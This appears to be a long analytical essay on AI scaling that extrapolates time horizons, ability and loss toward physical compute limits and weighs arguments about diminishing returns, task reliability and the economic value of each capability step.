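Horizons have grown much faster than the compute-only model allows. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the original doubling time for 2019 to 2025 as seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, or tenfold growth a year. Horizons and compute had previously grown at nearly the same rate, so under the model, compute would also have had to grow about tenfold a year, but OpenAI's compute only quadrupled in each of those years.

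The post attributes the faster pace mainly to reinforcement learning and estimates that two years of it put horizons about two years ahead of the old trend without any speedup in compute. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of training compute. That had not happened by November 2026, when Faisal reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached roughly a working week.

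On the old trend, models would reach a time horizon of one working week in 2027 or 2028, a little over a year before they reached one working month. The forecast slowdown would have delayed the one-week horizon by two years, but models reached it in 2026. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach a working month around the middle of 2027, about six years ahead of the forecast. These comparisons are uncertain because METR has changed its tasks twice since the original measurements, and the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks it includes.

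METR's tentative finding that AI assistance caused most of the recent speedup at Anthropic also counts against leaving labor out of the model. But none of this evidence shows what happens when compute is scarce, because compute has not yet been scarce. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so its AI researchers have had more and more chips for experiments. A test would come if compute growth slowed around 2028, as OpenAI's projections implied, while AI labor kept growing. Horizon growth would then slow almost in proportion to compute growth if experiments are the bottleneck, and much less if AI labor can replace them.

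## Extending the curves to the physical limits

Multiplying the orders of magnitude of compute still available by the gain from each one gives an estimate of how much capability physics leaves room for. The estimate below makes these assumptions:

- Growth starts from GPT-6 Astra's training run of 10^27 operations.
- Developers eventually run chips at Landauer's limit for a year and devote everything to one training run. All the sunlight that reaches Earth allows 17 more orders of magnitude, and the Sun's whole output allows 27.
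- Ability rises by 0.39 units per order of magnitude, the average for the three Llama families, and the line stays straight.
- The time horizon grows 4.2-fold per order of magnitude, as that slope and the horizon formula from Ho and colleagues imply.
- The reducible loss keeps falling as a power law, and developers never run out of training text.
- Better software, reinforcement learning and inference compute add nothing.

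| Scale | Each order of magnitude | 17 orders | 27 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | adds 0.39 units | adds 6.6 units | adds 10.4 units |
| Time horizon | × 4.2 | × 3 × 10^10 | × 5 × 10^16 |
| Reducible loss, Hoffmann's original constants | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 430 | ÷ 15,000 |
| Reducible loss, re-fitted constants | ÷ 1.5 | ÷ 1,100 | ÷ 64,000 |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on the ability scale, so 17 orders of magnitude more compute correspond to about six gaps of that size, and 27 orders to about ten.

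A model with a horizon of one working week today would reach about 700 million working years after 17 orders of magnitude. Nobody could time a person on such a task, but the number can also describe reliability. Ord compares METR's horizon to the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a system runs before it fails. A model with an infinite horizon would never fail at the kinds of task in the benchmark, but it could still lack skills that the benchmark does not test, such as creativity or learning on the job.

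Under METR's formula with a slope of 1, a model with a one-week horizon fails half of all week-long tasks. With three more orders of magnitude of compute, it would fail about one in 70, and with 17 more, about one in 30 billion.

Loss has much less room to improve. Increasing compute by 17 orders of magnitude would remove nearly all of the reducible loss, but total loss would fall by just 4% with Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, and by 2% with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues re-fitted.

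### How much the limit itself matters

If the physical limit is 1,000 times higher or lower than assumed, the ability estimate for 17 orders of magnitude shifts by 1.2 units, a little more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The horizon changes by a factor of 70, and the total loss changes by at most 0.0003 nats.

Ord helps explain this pattern by calling two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does. Ability and time horizon are similar in this sense, because one is roughly the logarithm of the other. But loss has a floor, so even unlimited progress on the other two scales would correspond to a small, finite change in loss.

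The next table applies the ability and horizon slopes to several possible limits, each for a run lasting one year.

| Energy and chips | Orders above 10^27 | Ability gained | GPT-4 to GPT-5 gaps | Horizon multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World electricity today, today's chips | 6 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 5,000 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth, chips as efficient as the brain | 11.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 10^7 |
| 10^15 watts on Earth, Landauer's limit | 15 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 2 × 10^9 |
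| Sunlight reaching Earth, Landauer's limit | 17 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 3 × 10^10 |
| The Sun's whole output, Landauer's limit | 27 | 10.4 | 9.9 | 5 × 10^16 |
| 200 billion Suns, Landauer's limit | 38 | 14.7 | 14 | 4 × 10^23 |

The row for brain-like efficiency reflects a dispute among forum writers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, had estimated that the brain's energy efficiency is about six orders of magnitude below the thermodynamic limit. The blogger Jacob Cannell objected that synapses do analog arithmetic, which needs far more energy than flipping a switch, and that moving signals around uses most of the energy. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* is a reply to Cannell. If Cannell is right, engineers may never much exceed the brain's efficiency.

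*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) puts the brain's power use at about 20 watts and treats Landauer-scale limits as conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware. At 10^15 operations a second, one of several estimates of its speed, the brain performs 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. That is 5.8 orders of magnitude below the ceiling in the main estimate, so on Cannell's view the room for growth would shrink from 17 orders of magnitude to about 11.

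The row for 10^15 watts concerns heat. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) argues that if computing keeps growing exponentially, its main bottleneck in the coming decades will be thermodynamics and Earth's finite capacity for heat, rather than data or capital. Releasing 10^15 watts would add about two watts per square meter of Earth's surface, roughly the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. If AI's power use tripled every year from 20 gigawatts, it would reach 10^15 watts in about ten years.

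Money would probably run out first, and solar panels add heat only where they absorb more light than the ground beneath them would have. But even if 10^15 watts were a strict limit, it would reduce the attainable capability by less than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Ord points out that the Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and that expansion beyond the solar system would be slow. If someone could use the energy of all these stars for one training run, it would add about four more gaps.

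If capability keeps rising linearly with the logarithm of compute, physical limits cap the ability of a single model, but fairly large errors in estimating those limits would barely change the cap. This is compatible with the view that diminishing returns merely slow progress, because that view concerns how long the gains take. More than a third of the gain from 17 orders of magnitude more compute would require only today's electricity supply and an enormous number of today's kind of chip. On the loss curve, by contrast, the physical limits hardly matter, because the first five orders of magnitude would remove over 80% of the reducible loss.

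### Steeper, shallower and bending lines

The slope is much less certain than the limit. The next table repeats the estimate using the lowest and highest slopes from the Llama families, with GPT-4 to GPT-5 gaps in parentheses.

| Slope, k | Ability after 17 orders | Ability after 27 orders | Horizon after 17 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (Llama 3.1) | 4.7 (4.5) | 7.5 (7.1) | × 3 × 10^7 |
| 0.168 (average) | 6.6 (6.3) | 10.4 (9.9) | × 3 × 10^10 |
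| 0.20 (Llama 2) | 7.8 (7.5) | 12.4 (11.8) | × 3 × 10^12 |

After 17 orders of magnitude of compute, the highest slope gives a result 3.1 units above the lowest. At the average slope, gaining another 3.1 units would take eight more orders of magnitude. The choice between the two Llama families with these slopes therefore changes the projection as much as a 100-million-fold error in the physical limit.

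A separate measurement, the scaling exponent of 0.45 in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, gives a result near the bottom of that range. After 17 orders of magnitude of compute growth, the horizon would be about 5 × 10^7 times longer, so a horizon of one working week would become about a million working years.

A bend in the line would matter even more. When Whitfill and colleagues let the exponent fall as compute grows, they used a formula in which each order of magnitude of compute adds a fixed fraction of the previous order's gain in log horizon. These gains have a finite sum, so the horizon has a maximum that no amount of compute can exceed. The table applies the same pattern to ability, starting from a gain of 0.39 units.

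| Gain shrinks with each order by | After 17 orders | After 27 orders | With unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.6 units | 10.4 units | No maximum |
| 5% | 4.5 units | 5.8 units | 7.7 units |
| 10% | 3.2 units | 3.6 units | 3.9 units |
| 20% | 1.9 units | 1.9 units | 1.9 units |

If each order of magnitude of compute adds 20% less capability than the one before, the physical limits hardly matter, because the first 17 orders provide 98% of the capability that compute can ever add. If each adds only 5% less, the limits still matter, and using the Sun's whole output would add more capability than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

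Existing data are not enough to distinguish these cases. Over four orders of magnitude, a 5% decline would lower the slope by about a fifth and a 10% decline by about a third. Both changes are smaller than the 40% difference between the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 slopes. The Llama 3.1 models alone suggest a far sharper bend, but this estimate comes from three models with wide margins of error. If gains kept shrinking as they did from the first step in that family to the second, going beyond the largest model's compute would add only about 3 ECI points, however much compute was added. That is an eighth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

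Some curves flatten without having an upper limit. For example, if the gain from the nth tenfold increase in compute were proportional to 1/n, ability would keep rising indefinitely, but more and more slowly.

Better software would move a developer further along the line without using more energy. Adding Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude of software gains to the 17 for sunlight on Earth gives 29, worth 11.2 units or nearly 11 gaps. If both counts start from GPT-6 Astra, the total is 27, the same as using the Sun's whole output with today's software. If software can improve that far, this route would be much easier than surrounding the Sun with solar panels.

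### What an extrapolation this long assumes

The Llama models used to estimate the ability slope cover about three orders of magnitude of compute, and the largest was trained with 1.4 orders of magnitude less compute than GPT-6 Astra. A forecast for 10^44 operations therefore extends more than 18 orders beyond the data, about six times the range of the data. The experiments used for the loss and horizon curves cover an only slightly wider range, around four orders.

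Fitted curves become less accurate outside their range, even far short of the physical limits. On one set of training runs, Videau and colleagues found that Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula was off by 0.8% on average within the fitted range and by 2.5% far outside it. Ho and colleagues' forecast extends only three years, to a model about 1.8 units above GPT-5, yet the upper end of its 95% interval for the time horizon is more than ten times the lower end.

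The confidence interval for the average Llama slope is 0.06 to 0.27. Across that interval, 17 orders of magnitude of compute would be worth 2 to 10 times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. This range assumes that the line is straight, so it leaves out the risk of a bend, which the data barely test.

The fit also holds methods and data quality fixed. Taken literally, the estimate assumes that a developer uses Meta's training recipe for a run of 10^44 operations, with as much training text as everyone in the world would speak in about 150,000 years. No developer will do this, so the estimate is useful only if other data, such as the results of a model's own attempts at problems, can sustain returns at about the same rate.

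Comparing the ability line with the loss curve gives another reason for doubt. If both hold, each ability gain the size of the GPT-4 to GPT-5 gap corresponds to cutting the reducible loss to about a third. That sounds plausible for the next gain, which would lower the loss by 0.028 nats, but the last of the six would lower it by only 0.00008 nats. A model could achieve that by raising its probability for the correct token from 1% to 90% at about one position in 55,000. The loss curve doesn't show whether those positions would be decisive steps in very hard arguments or just obscure names.

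Some evidence supports long straight lines. In Jones's experiments with Hex, ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of compute until the programs reached perfect play, and most of the work people want from AI has much more room for improvement than a small board game. But even the record for American weather forecasting covers nearly twelve orders of magnitude, compared with 17 for the proposed extrapolation, and new methods contributed to that record throughout. Without a better theory, a straight line over all 17 orders is a reasonable assumption, but it has not been measured.

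### Arguments that limits bind near human level

Some writers expect AI to reach limits long before it uses much of the Sun's energy. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh accepts that the physical limits on electronic machines are probably much higher than the biological limits on human brains, but adds that intelligence may have other limits that emerge from its complexity. An example is Dunbar's number, the 100 to 250 stable relationships a person can maintain, which researchers inferred from a correlation between brain size and group size in primates. Walsh sees no reason to think humans are close to such limits, and little reason to think the limits must be far above us.

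This is a fair objection to inferring great intelligence directly from great computing power. But it does not establish where the limit is, so it is equally consistent with a limit just above human ability and one far beyond it.

Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He agrees that speed, memory and energy have strict limits, and thinks that software may face even bigger obstacles. For example, a program that plays checkers perfectly cannot improve at checkers. Such ceilings apply to one task at a time, so they limit general ability only if most tasks people care about have them.

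A more specific case comes from *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It predicts that AI will level off at around the present level of human knowledge, "give or take a magnitude", and gives this chain of reasons:

1. Chips are improving more slowly than they used to.
2. Better algorithms could make up for this, but algorithms usually improve most when they are new.
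3. Both are useful only with more data, and developers already train on much of the best text.
4. AI could create new knowledge, but it would have to test its ideas in the real world, and experiments take time.
5. Even a very intelligent system could not predict a chaotic world far ahead.

The post concludes that the likely upper limit is an extremely intelligent person who somehow remembers all human knowledge.

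The fourth step is the strongest. Programs became superhuman at Go and chess by playing millions of simulated games, and nobody can simulate most of science or politics as accurately as a board game. The fifth step shows that some predictions are impossible, but not that people's predictions are already close to the best possible. The post's example was that nobody can predict the weather more than three days ahead, but GraphCast has since beaten the leading physics-based model on most measures at up to ten days.

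One commenter on the post replied that humans learn from much less data than language models do, so better algorithms must exist. The commenter also noted that neurons fire only 1 to 100 times a second and that a baby's brain has to fit through the birth canal, constraints that computers do not share. The author agreed that the argument about algorithms was the weakest, but suggested that evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance.

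Stiefel and Coggan argue in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence* that today's semiconductor technology uses too much energy for a superintelligence to emerge. They consider the technology orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, and they argue that a superintelligence would have to outdo a large population of humans rather than one person.

The conclusion depends heavily on how much computing a brain does. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, chips that perform 10^13 operations per joule would need 100 watts to match it. Matching eight billion brains would take 800 gigawatts, or about a quarter of the world's electricity. If the brain's figure were 1,000 times higher, today's chips would need far more power than humanity produces from all sources. Published estimates of the brain's speed span both figures. The argument also holds only for present chip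 technology, and only if machines need as much computation as brains do for the same work.

A similar dispute concerns the next few years. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, the researcher Dettmers asks readers to judge claims about superintelligence by the physical reality of computation. Dan Fu, a vice president at the cloud computing company Together AI, disputes the claim that AI is hitting a hardware wall. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu argues that developers use only a small part of what current chips can do, and that designing software and hardware together could yield another order of magnitude. On the average slope, an order of magnitude adds 0.39 units, about a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. That gain matters to a company planning its next model, but neither argument about current chips establishes what physics ultimately allows.

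### Arguments that the limits are far above us

By contrast, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems count. Their main reason is that computers have advantages that grow with compute, such as thinking faster, holding more in memory, copying themselves exactly and sharing what each copy learns. Genewein and colleagues expect that diminishing returns or hard limits on effective compute might determine the level AI finally reaches, but they leave open which of the two matters more.

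They also list limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. Signals cannot travel faster than light, some experiments run only in real time, measurements are never perfectly precise, and some mathematical questions have no computable answer. But they admit that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a particular achievement, such as "curing" aging, is possible. Even a correct list of limits is therefore little help in estimating how far ability could rise.

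Genewein and colleagues suggest that a single model could hit a barrier well before the physical limits, because current models learn mainly from human concepts and may be unable to form fundamentally new ones from raw data. They doubt that a model trained only on knowledge from before Newton could develop general relativity, however much text it had. If this barrier is real, extra compute would make each model faster and better informed without taking it far beyond human ideas, and new ideas would arrive only as fast as experiments could test them.

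Computational complexity may also limit what AI can gain from more compute, because for some problems each small increase in size multiplies the computation needed. Even an enormous computer can solve only slightly larger cases of these problems than an ordinary one. An essay by Gwern Branwen argues that this does not rule out superhuman AI, even if a fixed amount of computation adds less and less intelligence at each higher level. The essay quotes the technologist Nathan Myhrvold, who found such problems reassuring because people who work on the hardest mathematics "need never fear for lack of work". However, hard problems are hard for humans too, and Genewein and colleagues list several recent mathematical results produced by AI, including a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing, written out for the proof checker Lean. They add that clever approximations often do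 far better in practice than the worst-case theorems suggest.

The estimates above all concern a single model, but compute can also be used to run more copies of it. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter distinguishes rapid growth in computing resources from rapid growth in intelligence, and considers whether intelligence might have an upper bound even if computing speed kept growing. Genewein and colleagues argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running much faster than a person, would together amount to superintelligence even if none of them became more capable.

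The number of copies of a given model that can be run grows linearly with compute. A physical limit 1,000 times higher would allow 1,000 times as many copies, but would raise the ability of the best single model by only 1.2 units. The copies' combined achievements would depend on how well they divided the work and how much of it had to wait for experiments.

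## Judging what a step of capability is worth

Equal steps of capability can be worth different amounts. Suppose a job is worth $1,000 when a model does it correctly, and an unnoticed mistake costs $10,000. A model that succeeds 90% of the time loses $100 a job on average. At 99% it earns $890, and at 99.9% it earns $989. Each step cuts the failure rate tenfold, but the first is worth $990 a job and the second only $99. The value need not shrink this way for a buyer who wants the model to take on longer jobs.

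### Small errors and long tasks

If a task has n steps, a model succeeds at each with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result, the model finishes the task with probability p^n. The longest task it can finish half the time has

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Points gained | Steps completed at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | | 7 |
| 99% | 9 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.09 | 6,931 |

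Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but allows a task ten times as long. Each later row adds a tenth as much accuracy as the row before it, and still multiplies the length by ten.

This works only if the error rate can keep falling. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits a curve to scores on MMLU-Pro exam questions and finds that the largest models gain only 1 to 2 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a ceiling near 95%. If each step of a longer job had the same 95% ceiling, no model could complete more than 13 steps at least half the time. But the ceiling would not be evidence about longer jobs if it comes from mistakes in the answer key.

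*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how small errors add up. Each model was given a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure came from mistakes in carrying out the steps.

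The models had 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and all but the smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of a perfect record after 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink. Sinha and colleagues tested at most four sizes from each family, too few to fit a scaling law.

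Sinha and colleagues also let leading models reason before answering and measured the longest list of words each could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every step was equally reliable, these lengths imply success rates per step of 99.990%, 99.948% and 99.81%. A difference of 0.04 percentage points per step would let GPT-5 handle a list five times as long as Claude 4 Sonnet's. The models came from different companies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of compute. An ordinary program could do the sums perfectly, and they describe success at the task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

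Models that answered without reasoning first were more reliable on some steps than on others. When the researchers put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, these models made more mistakes at turn 100, and larger models were just as vulnerable. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem.

### Whether the failure rate stays constant

Ord (2025) applied the same reasoning to METR's time horizons in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Suppose a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the task's length is the time a person would need for it. Its success rate on a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is its 50% time horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the horizon as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

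The evidence for this model was reasonable but limited. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate, from which a constant failure rate predicts a horizon of 19 minutes at 80%. The measured horizon was 15 minutes, and the difference is within the margin of error. Across six models, Ord's curves fitted about as well as METR's, which have an extra adjustable parameter. The pattern did not hold for people, who completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would then predict 0.4% success on 12-hour tasks, but people succeeded more than 20% of the time.

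In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve:

success rate = exp(−(t / s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The fitted k was about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. The table shows how much the value of k matters for a model that completes 40-hour tasks half the time.

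| Success rate required | Task length, constant failure rate | Task length, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 133 hours | 296 hours |
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull's. Ord concludes that horizons at 99% reliability, which much useful work requires, are very uncertain.

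*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that such curves cannot establish that the failure rate falls during a task, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the rest have a half-life of four hours. The model completes 71% of half-hour tasks. From that result, a single constant failure rate would predict 6% success on four-hour tasks, but the model completes 25% of them, nearly all from the easier half. The failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant within every task.

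Repeated runs offer a better test. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long. If the rate falls as a task goes on, succeeding once at the longer task is more likely. In METR's older data, Zhao found that all five leading models succeeded in both of two runs more often than a constant or falling rate would allow. In the newer data, this result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. The test also assumes that hard tasks are equally common at every length, which the data cannot confirm.

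A rising failure rate could mean that early mistakes cause later ones, as in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. But the failure rate would also rise if the difficulty of tasks for AI grew faster than the time people need to do them. Testing the same task at several lengths could distinguish these explanations. Until then, a longer 50% horizon is good evidence that a model can attempt longer work, but weak evidence that it is reliable enough to work unsupervised.

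### Results that either exist or do not

A proof that is 90% complete may contain useful ideas, but it leaves the question open. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, open since 2008, is a recent example. It concerns polynomials of degree d in yes-or-no variables, with values between 0 and 1. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial's value varies appreciably, at least one variable must have a sizable influence on it, however many variables there are.

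The conjecture matters because a polynomial of this kind gives the probability that a quantum computer answers yes to a question about its input. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, then the most influential remaining bit, and so on until the answer hardly depends on the rest. On most random inputs, a quantum computer therefore cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer.

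PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the startup's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, completed a proof on the third day of a run. The proof checker Lean accepted it. If the company had stopped the run after two days, the conjecture would have remained open.

Equal steps in ability can have very different values when the result is all or nothing. Suppose a model's odds of proving a theorem are 1 to 1,000, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by five. Successive tenfold increases raise its chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, 2.4%, 11%, 38%, 76% and 94%. If the proof is worth $1 million, going from 0.1% to 0.5% is worth about $4,000, going from 38% to 76% about $370,000, and going from 76% to 94% about $180,000. Across a whole field, the value of each step depends on how many unsolved problems there are at each level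 of difficulty and how much their solutions matter.

The proof's own value is hard to state, because a result can be important to a field and have little immediate commercial value. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that some researchers had built their whole programs around the conjecture, but that people would very likely have proved it given some more years. On that view, the AI saved those years. The theorem also rules out a kind of quantum speedup that most experts did not expect to exist. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, points out that it limits how often a computer must read its data, not its total computing time, so practical quantum advantages remain possible.

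We also can't tell from one success how much compute the proof needed. Aaronson does not know how much of it came from PSI's research system and how much from the model. He was surprised that the conjecture was missing from OpenAI's mass release of AI-generated results a few weeks earlier, and assumed OpenAI had tried it.

Some apparent thresholds in capability come from how tasks are scored. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of multiplication, where one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. If accuracy per digit rises from 80% to 95%, the share of ten-digit answers that are correct rises from 11% to 60%. Lohn suggests dividing complex tasks into parts that improve predictably, which could help forecasters anticipate thresholds.

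### Contests and small leads

In a contest, the size of a lead can matter less than having one. A chess player who wins 55% of games against a rival, with no draws, is only 35 Elo points stronger but would win a 101-game match about 84% of the time. If a customer gives a whole contract to the best bidder, even a tiny lead could be worth the contract's full price.

Gundlach and colleagues argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that big spenders will eventually have little advantage. In their comparison of a big spender with a small one, both start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 operations. Better chips and software multiply the effective compute of both by 3.9 each year, and the big spender's growing budget raises its own yearly growth to 14-fold. The gap between their models' losses is

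gap = A × (C_small^(−α) − C_big^(−α))

C_small and C_big are the two developers' effective compute, A is 1,070 and α is 0.155. The table follows from these figures.

| Years | Big spender's budget | Gap in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 (the largest) |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 |

After 20 years, the big spender would need about as much money as the world economy produces in a year to lead by 0.01 nats.

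The argument assumes that both models learn to predict the same fixed body of text, so a larger model gains only rarer skills. Gundlach and colleagues also converted loss into MMLU scores, and the larger model's lead again widened and then narrowed. The lead lasted longer on tasks that required several correct answers in a row. Their data on real models were inconclusive, because cheap models had quickly closed in on the best ones but the gap between models of different sizes seemed constant or growing.

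Gundlach and colleagues accept that a small gap in loss can still matter in a contest, where an opponent can look for situations the weaker model handles badly. They calculate how much human text an ideal judge would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. By their formula, the judge would need about 13 tokens when the gap is largest and 220, or roughly a paragraph, after 20 years, though a real reader would need far more.

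*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the earlier paper, shows that the conclusion depends on the measure. All three of the earlier paper's authors also worked on the follow-up. The gap eventually closes on any measure with a maximum, such as a test score. If the measure has no maximum, then under mild conditions the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log C). Logarithmic returns grow faster than that, so the gap never closes.

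If the average Llama slope applied to these two developers, the big spender's lead in ability would grow by about 0.22 units a year. After ten years, the lead would be about twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the big spender's model would have a time horizon nearly 3,000 times as long as the other developer's. By then, however, the gap in loss would have shrunk to less than half its peak.

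Fogelson and colleagues use two software engineers to illustrate the choice of measure. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants it to be correct, so a model that nearly always succeeds is good enough. The other wants to hand over the longest job possible, so they keep benefiting from better models. Similarly, in chess, a cheap smartphone can now beat any human champion, so a stronger program doesn't help someone who only wants to beat people, though it still helps against other programs.

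Even when the small spender catches up in capability, its delay in reaching each new level grows. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the small spender takes about 19 years to reach the level that the big spender reaches in ten. That head start could be very valuable if the first developer to cross a threshold takes the market. By the same reasoning, limiting a rival's compute would delay a dangerous capability with a fixed threshold, but not prevent it permanently.

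The argument for convergence is therefore strongest for jobs with a clear "good enough" level, such as sorting mail or answering routine questions, and much weaker for contests and for work that people want to keep making longer.

### The rising price of a step

If returns are logarithmic and the price of compute stays the same, each step of capability costs ten times as much as the last. For a step's value to keep pace with its cost, it must also be ten times that of the last step. This could happen if Altman is right that value grows super-exponentially, but no general law guarantees it.

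Lohn used OpenAI's published results to estimate what it costs to improve a model's programming, assuming that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train. The last column shows the extra cost per percentage point gained.

| Training cost | Programs that work | Extra cost per point |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% | |
| $100 million | 74% | $9 million |
| $1 billion | 80% | $150 million |
| $1 trillion | 91% | $91 billion |

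The very poor returns in these figures apply to one test with a maximum score and assume that methods stay fixed. When Lohn wrote, a version of GPT-4 adapted for programming had already scored 94.4%, more than the forecast for a trillion-dollar model. Lohn also saw early signs that diminishing returns were slowing the growth of training compute, but the slowdown did not last. In November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that training compute was growing fivefold a year.

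Wages give a rough way to price longer tasks. If employers pay by the human time that an AI replaces, doubling the length of a task doubles its value. The measured slopes imply that ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 to 4.2 times as long, so at a constant hourly wage the value of each task would grow more slowly than the cost of training. For value to keep up with cost, each doubling in length would have to make a task three to five times as valuable. Ben West, a participant in Tremlett and Ord's discussion, called a constant hourly wage an implausible simplification. A developer can also increase revenue by selling the same model to more customers.

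The comparison looks better for developers over time. The cost of leading training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year, while time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year. But much of that growth came from better software and more reasoning, so it doesn't show what the extra training compute was worth. Time horizons also measure the length of tasks with checkable answers that models complete half the time, and such work may be worth far less than reliable work of the same length.

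Revenue is a more direct measure of value. According to charts OpenAI has published, its compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year. The company argues that more compute leads to better models, more users and more money to spend on compute. Its spending commitments for 2026 continue the trend in compute.

Ord accepts the figures but doubts that compute caused the revenue. If it had, revenue would be a power law in compute with an exponent of almost exactly 1, and the exponent would have stayed there while OpenAI changed how it trained and ran its models. Ord thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford, and doubts that ten times the compute in one year would have brought in ten times the revenue. Equal growth in compute and revenue also does not show that the spending is profitable. If a company spends $2 for every $1 it earns, tripling both spending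 and revenue triples its losses.

Developers can keep buying increasingly expensive steps of capability only while investors expect the returns to justify them, as Epoch AI noted in an earlier study of training costs. Fogelson and colleagues therefore treat revenue as an especially important measure of capability. If revenue stops growing fast enough, big developers will have to slow their spending, and smaller ones could start to catch up in compute itself.
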